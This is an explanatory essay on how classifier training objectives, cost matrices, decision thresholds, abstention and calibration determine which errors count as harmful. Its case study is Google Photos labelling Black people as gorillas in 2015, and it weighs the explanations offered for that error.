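# Harmful classifier errors and the training objectives behind them

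## How a classifier is told which errors matter

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a spam filter or a program that screens job applications or labels the pictures on a phone. Engineers usually build one by collecting examples with known answers and running a training procedure that adjusts the program until one number, the average loss, stops falling. The way the loss is calculated determines how much each kind of error counts, and in many systems nobody chose this deliberately. The program can then do well on average and still make errors that insult or endanger people, as when Google Photos labelled a picture of two Black people "gorillas" in 2015. People disagree about how much of the blame for such errors belongs to the training objective rather than to the data or the company that shipped the product.

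### Scores and losses

A photo labeller with four labels (person, dog, tree and lamppost) gives each photo four scores that add up to 1. A score of 0.60 for "tree" is an estimated 60% chance that the photo shows a tree. By default, the labeller displays the label with the highest score. The scores depend on many adjustable numbers inside the program, called parameters. Training runs photos with known labels through the program, computes the error in their scores, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers then test the labeller on photos that were not used in training, because a program can do well on its training photos just by memorising them.

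A loss function expresses how wrong a prediction is as a number. Hardt and Recht's textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), defines it broadly, as any function that takes a prediction and a true answer and returns a number. The simplest is 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is the share of predictions that are wrong. This loss is hard to use in training because a small change in one parameter usually changes no labels. The average then stays the same, so it can't be used to decide which way to adjust the parameter.

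Engineers therefore train on a smoother stand-in. For images this is nearly always cross-entropy, which Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026), in *When Labels Have Structure*, describe as still the default almost everywhere in the field. Its general form is

$$L = -\sum_i p(i)\,\log q(i)$$

where q(i) is the score for label i and p(i) is the target for that label. When each photo has one recorded answer, p is 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest, and the sum shrinks to minus the logarithm of the score for the true label. Here are four photos with invented scores:

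| Photo shows | person | dog | tree | lamppost | Label displayed | 0-1 loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a person | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | person | 0 | 0.36 |
| a lamppost | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | tree | 1 | 1.20 |
| a person | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | tree | 1 | 1.20 |
| a person | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | dog | 1 | 1.20 |

The average 0-1 loss is 0.75 and the average cross-entropy is about 0.99. The last three rows have identical losses, although hardly anyone would call the errors equally bad. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) makes this point with nearly the same pair of errors, noting that mistaking a lamppost for a tree is a small problem for a self-driving car, while mistaking a person for a tree is a very large one. Cross-entropy does penalise confident errors more heavily. If the score for "person" in the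 last row fell to 0.01, the loss would rise to 4.61. But it doesn't account for harm, because the loss is the same whether the missing probability went to "tree" or to "dog".

A classifier trained with the plain loss will still confuse things that look alike more often, but the loss does not penalise harmful confusions more than others. In *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*, Turney describes the familiar error rate as a special case of a cost matrix, a table that gives a penalty for each possible confusion. For the error rate, every penalty is 1. He complains that most of the machine-learning literature ignores every other kind of cost.

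Bertinetto and colleagues measured the severity of mistakes made by well-known image classifiers on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled pictures. They defined severity by how far up a tree of concepts one must go to find a category that covers both the true class and the wrong one. Newer models made far fewer mistakes than older ones, but their mistakes were about as severe. The organisers of the ImageNet competition had once reported a similar measure, but dropped it because it ranked the entrants in the same order as simpler measures did. That was a fair reason to drop it from a contest, though it wouldn't justify ignoring severity when evaluating a product.

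Chan and colleagues built a loss that uses a tree of classes and found that it beat plain cross-entropy on accuracy in 15 of 18 pairings of model and dataset. But distance in a tree is only a rough guide to harm. A taxonomy of species puts humans right beside the great apes, so a loss built on it would assign one of its smallest penalties to the Google Photos error of labeling Black people as gorillas.

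### Counting errors

To see what a labeller gets wrong, engineers lay out its results in a confusion matrix, which sets the true classes against the labels displayed. Suppose 1,000 photos include 50 of dogs, and consider only the label "dog":

| | Photo shows a dog | Photo shows no dog |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "dog" | 40 (true positives) | 30 (false positives) |
| Not labelled "dog" | 10 (false negatives) | 920 (true negatives) |

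Four measures come out of these four cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all photos handled correctly | 960 / 1,000 = 96% |
| False positive rate | share of non-dog photos wrongly labelled "dog" | 30 / 950 ≈ 3.2% |
| False negative rate | share of dog photos missed | 10 / 50 = 20% |
| False discovery rate | share of "dog" labels that are wrong | 30 / 70 ≈ 43% |

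The 3.2% and the 43% are both based on the same thirty photos. They differ so much because only 5% of the photos show dogs. This percentage is the base rate, which is how common a class is in a population. If half the photos showed dogs, the same false positive and false negative rates would give a false discovery rate of about 4%. Quoting one of these figures without the others can make the labeller look much better or worse than it is.

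Accuracy is the least informative of these measures. A program that never output "dog" would score 95% on these photos, because only 5% of them show dogs. A machine-learning course from Google gives a more extreme example, in which a class appears 1% of the time and a model that never predicts it scores 99%, but the course also notes that accuracy is often the default measure. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that is now under review, advises organisations to weigh errors by their consequences. For example, when a program filters CVs, a false positive wastes an interview, while a false negative denies a qualified candidate the chance of a job.

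Even the full matrix doesn't show which things were misclassified. The thirty false positives might all be lampposts, or twelve of them might be people, all from one ethnic group, and the four measures would be the same in either case.

### Five places where intent enters

Designer intent means how bad the designers would rate each error if asked to rate them all. It can enter a classifier at five points: the available labels, the target recorded in the data, the loss, the weights and the threshold.

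Developers choose the labels first. If the only labels are "person", "dog", "tree" and "lamppost", the classifier must give a photo of a horse one of those four. Turney mentions an extra row in the cost matrix for an "unknown" class, which lets the classifier leave a case unlabelled and pass it on. The choice of labels also determines which insulting errors are possible, since a classifier without the label "dog" cannot label a person as a dog.

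The target is the quantity that training treats as the right answer. For the photo labeller, it might be the word an annotator typed after a two-second look, which the photo's owner would not always accept. In hiring, the target is further from what the user of the system wants. An employer wants good employees, but a program needs something specific and measurable to predict, as Passi and Barocas (2019) point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. This measurable stand-in is called a proxy label. It may correlate with a protected characteristic such as sex or race, or contain more measurement error for some groups than for others. Sometimes another target would have served the business just as well with less harm. *FairTargetSim* (2024), which presents a simulator that trains two models on two definitions of the same target, attributes part of the problem to the division of labour. Developers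 take the target as given, and managers outside the technical team do not realise how much it matters.

Designers could give each confusion, meaning each way of mistaking one label for another, its own cost in the loss. Four labels make twelve confusions, so this is manageable. But real costs vary from case to case. Turney observes that a missed fraud costs more when more money is at stake, and that a misdiagnosis may do more damage in an elderly patient. Likewise, the label "dog" under a person's photo might be a joke in one family's album and a slur in another's. Turney's partial remedy is to split the classes, so that "sick" becomes "sick-and-young" and "sick-and-elderly". *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) goes further and argues that no explicit mathematical function can capture everything a developer wants, though its argument concerns general-purpose AI, where the wants are open-ended.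 For a small classifier, the more common problem is probably that nobody specified the costs.

A class weight multiplies the loss on one class so that errors on it count more, and a group weight does the same for one group of people. By default, all examples are weighted equally. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) lists four common training losses, including cross-entropy, that each give every example a weight of one divided by the number of examples. A group that appears in 2% of the photos therefore makes up 2% of the terms in the average, and if the labeller fails on half of that group, overall accuracy drops by one percentage point.

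Class weights can raise the loss for errors on a particular class, but they can't distinguish among those errors. If "person" has a weight of 5, the loss for the person labelled "tree" rises from 1.20 to 6.02, while the loss for the lamppost stays at 1.20. The loss for the person labelled "dog" also rises to 6.02, because the weight depends on the true class and not the predicted one. The weighted cross-entropy in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025) has this form, since it replaces the different costs of getting a class wrong with their average.

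The last step is to set the threshold, the score above which the system acts. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide to the widely used software library scikit-learn, separates the statistical problem (what is the chance of rain?) from the decision (should I take an umbrella?). For two-class problems the library hard-codes a threshold of 0.5, which the guide calls "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". It gives the example of tumour detection, where missing a cancer does far more harm than another round of tests, so a doctor would want the program to flag patients even at scores well below 0.5. With spam, a false alarm can be the worse error. In Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a threshold of 0.5 sends an email with a score of 0.51 to the spam folder, and a threshold of 0.95 leaves it in the inbox. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) states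 plainly that choosing the threshold is a value judgement.

The threshold matters for any argument about blame because a loss function that treats all errors alike doesn't prove that the whole system does. If a labeller's scores are accurate probabilities, its owners can train it with plain cross-entropy and account for some errors being worse than others afterwards, for instance by displaying "dog" only when its score is above 0.95.

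### Misencoding, and failing to learn

A classifier misencodes its designers' intent when the costs implied by these five choices, taken together, differ from the costs the designers would state. This is a narrow version of what *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) calls misspecification, the gap between what a designer intended and what they implemented. Misencoding can happen without a bad motive, and often without anyone making a decision, because leaving a default of 1 in every cell is enough to cause it. It is also easy to allege with hindsight, because few teams write their costs down beforehand, and after a scandal designers will state a high cost for the error in question.

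Some harmful errors occur because a classifier fails to learn a good objective, rather than because the objective was misencoded. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) distinguish the two cases in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", whereas with a right objective the harm comes from poor data or a model too simple for the task. A program can also learn a wrong rule that fits all its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A labeller whose training photos of people all came from well-lit rooms could mislabel people at dusk for much the same reason.

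The thought experiment works well for a bad proxy label, since more data would only reproduce it more faithfully. It works less well for the penalties that the loss assigns to different errors. If every photo has one clear answer and learning is perfect, the classifier makes no errors, so the penalties don't matter. They matter when learning is imperfect, because some errors will remain and the loss influences which ones. So one engineer can attribute an insulting label to having too few photos of some group, another can attribute it to the lack of an extra penalty on that confusion, and both can be right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper about much larger disasters, recommends tracing a failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or some interaction of them before blaming the objective, and this advice applies to small failures too.

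Several kinds of evidence can help trace a harmful error to the training objective. A single case, such as the Google Photos error, proves that a harmful error happened but usually leaves its cause open, because outsiders can't see the loss or the data. Decision theory can identify the best action when the probabilities are accurate and we know how bad each error would be, but it can't establish whether a company's program had accurate probabilities. Controlled experiments, in which researchers train the same model twice and change only the loss or the weights, come closest to showing that the objective causes an error, at least for that model and dataset. Records of deployed systems show harm at full scale, with many possible causes that are hard to separate. Tests on a finished classifier can show that its errors fall more heavily on one group, but not why.

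## The 2015 Google Photos error and the explanations offered for it

### From the launch to the blocked label

Google launched Photos in May 2015 at its annual developer conference. The app automatically sorted users' pictures into folders such as "dogs" or "birthday party". The first mistakes people noticed were harmless. That same month, a technology site found the app tagging dogs as horses, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*.

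On Sunday 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old programmer in Brooklyn, was scrolling through his pictures in Google Photos. He recalled in WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) that the app had correctly filed his brother's graduation. But it had put photos of him and a friend at a concert, both Black, in a folder called "gorillas". Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, reports that the folder held more than 80 photos, all from one concert. Racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries, so this was a far worse mistake than labelling a dog as a horse. Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter.

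Yonatan Zunger, then Google's chief architect of social products, replied about two hours later and asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. A spokeswoman said Google was "appalled and genuinely sorry". USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015) reported that the company's first fix didn't work. Google therefore stopped the app from labeling any photo "gorilla". Alciné told Mashable that the label was gone from his app within 15 hours.

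Google promised longer-term fixes. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes how the app handled searches of 40,000 images, including many of animals, more than two years later. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking all four words. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked.

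*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) describes a smaller test, in which reporters loaded 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects into four companies' apps and searched for the animals by name.

| App | Search for gorillas | Search for other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | nothing | found most, including lemurs, but no baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys |
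| Apple Photos | only pictures containing the written word, such as a roll of Gorilla Tape | found particular animals, but not most primates |
| Microsoft OneDrive | nothing | nothing |
| Amazon Photos | a mixture of primates | similarly over-inclusive |

Google's app could find baboons and orangutans in 2018 but not in 2023, so the company had apparently extended its block to them. A test with 44 images can reveal a missing label but can't measure how often an app would mistake a person for an animal.

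The 2023 result may be out of date. No news outlet appears to have published a later test for gorillas, and in September 2024 Google changed the app's search to accept descriptions in everyday language. Google still seems to block some search words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports a user's complaint that searches for "cannabis" and "weed" return nothing, while "hemp" brings up the pictures.

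### Equal costs for every error

In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell attributes the error to the loss function. He has no objection to training a classifier for plain accuracy when it only supplies probabilities to another part of a system, for example 70% for a Norfolk terrier and 30% for a Norwich terrier, and leaves the decision to that part. But when software automatically posts the classifier's answer as a label, he argues, the posting is an action with consequences, and unless the classifier is perfect, a designer has to specify how bad each possible mistake would be. Russell considers it "almost certain" that Google's algorithm minimised a fixed loss that gave every error the same penalty, in which case mistaking a person for a gorilla would have counted the same as mistaking one terrier for the other.

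This explanation is plausible, since equal misclassification costs are the default and setting unequal ones looks like a huge job. A classifier with n labels has n(n − 1) possible confusions, or 999,000 for a thousand labels and about 4 million for two thousand. Russell doubts that Google could have specified all these costs in advance even if it had tried.

Zunger's tweets also fit the diagnosis. He called the error "high on my list of bugs you 'never' want to see happen", meaning he thought it unusually harmful. Among the planned fixes he listed "words to be careful about in photos of people". Google would hardly have needed to plan such a list if the released app had already contained an effective one. So at least one senior person at Google seems to have had a roughly correct sense of how harmful different errors were, while the software didn't weight them accordingly. But Zunger said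 all this after the scandal broke, when anyone would have called the error serious.

The premise that Google penalized all errors equally is still an inference, since Google never published the loss and Russell concedes that it is unclear exactly how the error occurred. Equal penalties could also have taken a different form from the one Russell describes. Some labellers give each label its own yes-or-no score, so that one photo can carry several labels. With the usual loss function for such a labeller, a score of 0.60 for "gorilla" on a photo without a gorilla gives a loss of 0.92, whether the photo shows a boulder or a person. Russell's point would still hold in that case. It would be weaker if Google had trained with equal penalties and then added a safeguard before displaying labels, which failed in this case. Zunger said that Google "used to have a problem" with people tagged as dogs,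 so the company had evidently dealt with a similar confusion before, but he didn't say whether it had done so by improving the recognition or by restricting the labels.

Russell's remedy is for the classifier to treat the costs as uncertain. It would ask its designers questions, such as whether mistaking a dog for a cat is worse than mistaking a person for an animal, and it would decline to label some images. The designers would not have to set all 4 million costs individually, because one answer about people and animals fills in hundreds of entries. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was less optimistic when he spoke to WNYC in 2015. He thought that people would have to explain specific mistakes to the machine, with thousands or millions of examples. That objection is weaker now, because a current language model could probably draft a passable list of the most insulting confusions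 from the many discussions of insults in its training text.

### Too few photos and too few testers

Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology gave The New York Times a different explanation. They said the company had not put enough photos of Black people in its training collection and had not asked enough employees to test the feature before releasing it to the public.

A lack of dark-skinned people in the training photos could plausibly have contributed to the error. If nearly all the people in those photos have light skin, a classifier can learn to treat light skin as a clue that a photo shows a person, and a dark-skinned face in poor light lacks that clue. Metz describes a clear case of this kind of damage at Clarifai, a New York start-up that was training a pornography filter on pictures from pornography sites and stock-photo agencies. The people in the stock photos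 were mostly white, unlike those in the pornography, so the filter was learning to treat Black people as pornographic. Deborah Raji, who worked there, noticed the problem in 2017. The training examples themselves linked race to pornography, and penalizing one kind of error more heavily would not have removed that link from the data.

Alciné leaned towards this kind of explanation. He told the BBC he wanted to know what images and people Google had used in training. He later compared building such a system to making lasagna, where a mistake with the ingredients early on ruins the whole dish.

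A later incident gives some support to the second half, about testing. According to a person who worked at Google at the time, the company's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and the company fixed the problem before release. The account comes from one anonymous source and concerns a different product, but it suggests that Google's staff could catch such an error when they looked.

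Google may have been less likely to catch the error in 2015 because few of its employees were Black. USA Today reported that African Americans made up 2% of the company's workforce, and it quoted critics who blamed the error on the industry's lack of diversity. If 50 employees picked at random from such a workforce had tried the app on their own photos, there would have been a 36% chance that none of them was Black. Hiring more Black engineers would have lowered that chance and might have changed who chose the training photos, but it wouldn't have changed the default loss function.

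The data explanation doesn't specify how many examples would have been "enough". The former employees gave no figures that appeared in print, and they were speaking eight years after the event. Whenever a classifier fails on some group, one can say that it needed more examples of that group, and the claim is very hard to refute without a number.

### Zunger's account

In his tweets, Zunger pointed to the difficulty of recognising people in photos. The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015) quotes him saying that such problems can come from obscured faces and from the different contrast processing needed for different skin tones and lighting. He also said that people "of all races" had once been tagged as dogs for similar reasons. In a 2017 essay, written after he left Google, he said that the training data had included "a wide range of people of all races and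 colors" and that the system had also labelled white people as dogs and seals.

If that is right, the labeller confused people with animals in general, and one of these confusions happened to match a racist insult. Labelling a white man "seal" is a joke, but labelling a Black woman "gorilla" repeats a slur that her family may have heard for generations. Pictures marked "person", "seal" and "gorilla" contain no information about that difference, so a labeller trained only on such pictures couldn't learn it, however many there were. Zunger's account therefore fits Russell's explanation better than it fits that of his former colleagues.

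Other companies' products give some support to the view that these errors affect people of every race. Flickr's tagging feature, also new in 2015, labelled both a Black man and a white woman as apes. Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, mentions a white colleague whose children had appeared under "Animal" on an iPhone. But Kayser-Bril also found that darkening a cartoon character's skin was usually enough to make Google's labelling service call it an animal, so errors that affect every race can still affect one much more than others.

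Zunger did not say how often either error occurred. The software may have labeled one white person a seal for every Black person it labeled a gorilla, or one for every thousand, and these would be very different situations. He had also been in charge of the products involved, which gave him a reason to prefer an explanation in which nobody had forgotten to include Black people.

Zunger's disagreement with the former employees may be smaller than it looks. A collection in which 3% of the people are Black covers all races and could still have too few photos of Black people. Zunger also concedes in his essay that photographers' standards for a good picture favour white faces. A training set could therefore include plenty of photos of Black people, many of them badly exposed.

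### Testing the explanations against each other

The 80 mislabelled photos in the folder came from one concert and featured the same friend, so they are closer to one error repeated 80 times than to 80 separate errors. Alciné tweeted that the app was doing this only with his photos of her. This suggests that something about those pictures, perhaps the lighting combined with her skin tone, repeatedly triggered the error, which is consistent with both the data explanation and Zunger's remarks about contrast. The folder also shows that any safeguards the app had could fail repeatedly. It doesn't show how often the app mislabelled other Black users, or whether it mislabelled white users less often.

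Training data helps explain how often the error occurs, but not why the app treated "gorilla" on a photo of a person as an ordinary label to display. The explanation for that is the lack of a specific penalty for this error in the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users upload 10 million photos of Black people and the labeller calls one in 100,000 of them a gorilla, producing 100 insulting labels. Better training photos might cut the rate to one in a million, but that would still leave ten, and any of them could end up on Twitter.

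Google stopped the insulting label in less than a day, far too quickly to have collected new training photos. A rule about which labels to show was therefore enough to prevent the insult, whatever had caused the confusion. This doesn't prove that Russell is right about the cause, since switching off a label works just as well when the data is at fault. Switching off the label also did nothing to improve recognition. An app that never shows the label "gorilla" may still fail to find a Black user's friends when the user searches for people.

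The data explanation implies that Google could bring the label back once it had enough varied photos. By 2023 the label was still missing, although a spokesman, Michael Marconi, said that the company had improved its technology partly by diversifying its image datasets. Perhaps recognition had not improved enough. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer-vision researcher at Rice University, speculated instead that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from humans and were unwilling to risk another mistake. If he was right, better data had removed most of the errors, but the label was still withheld because of the harm the remaining few could do.

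The two causes can also combine to weaken Russell's remedy. An extra penalty for labelling people as gorillas affects training only through the photos of people in the training set. If few of those photos show Black people, and the labeller already gets those few right, the penalty multiplies a loss that is close to zero and changes very little. The error then appears only after release. A penalty in training could therefore have failed for the reason the former employees gave. A rule applied at the display stage doesn't depend on having such photos in the training set, but it does need scores that are lower when a label is less likely to be right. If the labeller had given "gorilla" a score of 0.99 on Alciné's concert photos, the label would have passed most thresholds.

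Poor coverage or poor exposure of dark-skinned faces probably caused the confusion, and the app probably showed the label because applying it wrongly carried no special penalty. Kayser-Bril lists unbalanced data, racist tagging by annotators and a failure to optimise for fairness as possible reasons for errors of this kind, and says that nobody can identify the precise causes without an independent audit. For the 2015 error, an auditor would need the training photos, the loss function, the rules for displaying labels and the scores on Alciné's photos.

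### The blocked label as a statement of cost

When the New York Times asked why the app still couldn't find monkeys or apes, Marconi said that Google had decided the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, had supported removing the label "at least for a while". She weighed the harm of repeating a racist stereotype against how often anyone needs to label a gorilla. She also pointed out that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion glitch will surface.

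These are statements about how harmful an error is, of the kind Russell says a designer must supply, and they took effect only after a label had offended someone. They also show that Google could have prevented this by treating a handful of labels as too harmful to show, without filling in millions of numbers.

Blocking is a crude way to do this, because it ignores what is in the photo. It lowers the false positive rate for "gorilla" to zero but raises the false negative rate to 100%. Russell says that by 2018 the app would not name a gorilla even in a very clear picture of one with two babies. Google was less blunt in 2020, when its labelling service tagged a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as "gun" and the company responded by showing that label only when the score is very high. Decision theory can determine how high the score should be, given how harmful an error would be.

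Google also weighed this error differently in different products. In January 2018, when Photos did not label gorillas, Google Assistant and the image-recognition service that Google sells to businesses identified them correctly, according to The Guardian's *Google's solution to accidental algorithmic racism* (2018). Google evidently had software that could recognise a gorilla and chose not to use the label in people's personal albums.

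It is less clear whether Google was weighing harm to the people insulted or harm to itself. Marconi spoke of harm and Ordóñez of reputation. An insulting label that makes the news causes both, but one that no journalist notices does the company almost no harm. A list of blocked words also covers only the insults that somebody has thought of or complained about. In 2018, Wired uploaded more than 10,000 images from facial-recognition research and searched for "African american", and the app returned only a picture of grazing antelope.

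## What decision theory says about unequal error costs

Google raised the score its labelling service requires before it shows the label "gun", but only after a complaint. Decision theory gives a way to calculate such a threshold in advance, provided that someone can say how bad each error would be and that the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities. The calculation is short, and most of the difficulty is in meeting those two conditions.

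### The expected-cost rule

A cost matrix has a row for each label the classifier can give and a column for each thing the photo can show. The entry C(i, j) is the cost of giving label i when the truth is j, and a correct label usually costs 0. The rule is to give the label with the lowest expected cost:

$$\text{expected cost of label } i = \sum_j p(j)\,C(i,j)$$

Here p(j) is the probability that the photo shows j, which in practice is estimated by the classifier's score. If every error costs 1, the expected cost of a label is the chance that it is wrong, so the rule picks the label with the highest score, as an ordinary classifier does. With unequal costs, the rule can pick a less likely label. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

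With two classes the rule reduces to a single threshold. Suppose a doctor has to decide from a scan whether to order a biopsy, and p is the probability of cancer. A needless biopsy (a false positive) costs C_FP and a missed cancer (a false negative) costs C_FN. Ordering the biopsy has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP, and not ordering it has an expected cost of pC_FN. The biopsy is the cheaper choice when

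$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a missed cancer is 99 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the probability threshold for a biopsy is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. Only the ratio matters, so the doctor doesn't have to express either cost in money.

Someone still has to choose the ratio. In *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019) ask whether missing a malignant tumour is 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, and leave the answer to whoever uses the classifier. The thresholds for ordering a biopsy would be cancer probabilities of about 9%, 1% and 0.1%, respectively. A patient with a 5% chance of cancer would go home under the first ratio and have a biopsy under the other two.

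### A photo that might show a gorilla

Suppose a labeller gives a dim concert photo these invented scores: gorilla 0.55, person 0.44, dog 0.01. The table compares the case where all errors cost the same with one where labelling a person "gorilla" costs 100 and every other error costs 1.

| Label | Expected cost, all errors equal | Expected cost, person as "gorilla" costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| gorilla | 0.44 + 0.01 = 0.45 | 44 + 0.01 = 44.01 |
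| person | 0.55 + 0.01 = 0.56 | 0.56 |
| dog | 0.55 + 0.44 = 0.99 | 0.99 |

The labeller displays "gorilla" when the costs are equal and "person" under the second matrix. With that matrix, it would choose "gorilla" over "person" only if the score for "gorilla" were more than 100 times the score for "person". If the two scores add up to nearly 1, the score for "person" would have to be below about 1%.

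The second matrix can also make the labeller call an almost certain gorilla a person. If a clear photo of a real gorilla is scored gorilla 0.98 and person 0.02, the expected cost of "gorilla" is 2 and that of "person" is 0.98, so the labeller chooses "person". Displaying no label would be better.

### Declining to label

Abstention can be added to the matrix as another row, with the same cost whatever the photo shows. Suppose that cost is 0.3, so that a missing label is about a third as bad as an ordinary wrong one. For the concert photo, abstaining then has a lower expected cost (0.3) than "person" (0.56), and it also has the lowest expected cost for the clear photo of the gorilla.

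When all errors cost 1, this becomes Chow's rule, which Chow derived in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule in a form where a classifier abstains when its top score is no higher than 1 minus the cost of abstaining. If abstaining costs 0.3, the classifier assigns a label only when that label's score is above 0.7.

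With the cost of 100 in place, even a high-scoring "gorilla" label is used only if the score for "person" is below 0.3%, because 100 × 0.003 = 0.3. Gorillas have faces and hands, so the labeller might never score "person" below 0.5% on a photo of one. The label "gorilla" would then never appear, although nobody removed it. Elkan describes the extreme case, in which some other choice costs no more whatever the truth is, so the best policy never uses the label. That would happen here if the designers assigned a cost of 0.3 or more even to a correct "gorilla".

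Costs of 100 and 0.3 make one insult as bad as 333 unlabelled photos, which many people would call far too lenient. If one insult were as bad as a million unlabelled photos, its cost would be 300,000, and the score for "person" would have to be below one in a million before the label could be shown. To be reasonably sure that such a score was accurate, Google would need about three million photos with that score, none of them showing a person. No available evidence could have justified showing the label, so blocking it looks less crude.

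*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the cost of abstaining is hard to state. A team can instead cap the share of abstentions, for example at 5% of photos, and minimise the errors on the rest. But the cap implicitly sets a cost, since it determines how many extra errors the team will accept to avoid one more abstention.

Chow's rule also catches only one of the two situations in which a classifier should abstain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity, where the classes overlap or the model can't distinguish them, from novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. A labeller can give a very confident score to a kind of photo that wasn't in its training data. Catching those photos requires a separate check that compares each one with the training set before the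 labeller scores it.

### Why the training loss can stay the same

None of these calculations changed the training. They need only accurate probabilities, and plain cross-entropy already pushes a classifier towards those. Suppose 70% of blurry photos of a certain kind show dogs. If the labeller gives each of them a probability q of "dog", its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9, and it reaches its minimum of 0.61 at q = 0.7, the true proportion.

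A classifier is calibrated when cases scored at 70% turn out positive about 70% of the time. If the whole set of scores is calibrated, the expected costs are right on average for any cost matrix. Elkan therefore recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. Hartnett and colleagues did this with trained image classifiers and lowered the average cost of errors, but lost some accuracy.

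Keeping the costs out of training lets users with different costs share one classifier. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that supplies one skin-disease classifier to many clinics. The clinics offer different treatments, so the cost of the same mistake varies between them, and it changes when a new treatment arrives. Each clinic can apply its own cost matrix to the same scores.

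The labeller can also get the right label without unequal costs. Elkan gives a formula for correcting scores when a class is rarer in use than in training. It amounts to multiplying the odds between two classes by the change in their relative frequency. Suppose the training set held as many gorillas as people, while users' albums hold 10,000 photos of people for every photo of a gorilla. The concert photo's scores of 0.55 and 0.44 give odds of 5 to 4 for a gorilla. After the correction the odds are 1 to 8,000, and the labeller displays "person" even if all errors cost the same.

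Nobody outside Google knows whether the scores in its Photos app already allowed for this. If they didn't, the uncorrected scores contributed to the 2015 error. But the correction assumes that people look the same in albums as in the training photos, which may not hold at a badly lit concert. It also fails on very confident errors, since the same correction would lower a gorilla score of 0.9999 only to about 50%.

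### When the scores are not good enough

Developers rarely check calibration, according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), and a neural network can be accurate even when its scores are badly calibrated. The usual remedy is to fit a correction to the scores after training, using held-out examples. *CalArena* (2026) compares dozens of such methods, but many are designed to achieve a weaker property than the expected-cost rule requires.

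Zhao and colleagues prove that if only the top score is calibrated, a user can rely on it for one narrow task, which is to give a label or say "I don't know" when all wrong labels are equally bad. To rely on the scores under an arbitrary cost matrix, the user needs the whole set to be calibrated together. In the gorilla example, the decision depends on the 0.44 for "person", which a check of top scores would never examine. But the number of possible combinations of scores grows exponentially with the number of labels, so no dataset could cover them all for a classifier with many labels.

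Zhao and colleagues propose decision calibration as a partial solution. It requires the predicted average cost to match the real one for every decision problem with up to a fixed number of possible actions. The amount of data needed then grows much more slowly. The method improved decisions on photos of skin lesions and on ImageNet, but Zhao and colleagues stress that its guarantee covers only averages over everyone.

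A score that is calibrated on average can greatly understate the risk for some photos. Suppose a labeller gives each of 10,000 photos a 0.2% chance of showing a person, and 20 of them do. The score is perfectly calibrated, and the expected cost of displaying "gorilla" is about 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 for abstaining. But if 200 of the photos are dim and 18 of the 20 photos of people are among them, the chance that a dim photo shows a person is 9%, and the true expected cost of labelling it "gorilla" is 9.

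Recalibrating wouldn't help, because all 10,000 photos would get the same new score. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) treats this kind of loss separately from miscalibration and sets bounds on it for two-class problems. To reduce this loss, the labeller has to learn to tell the dim photos from the rest.

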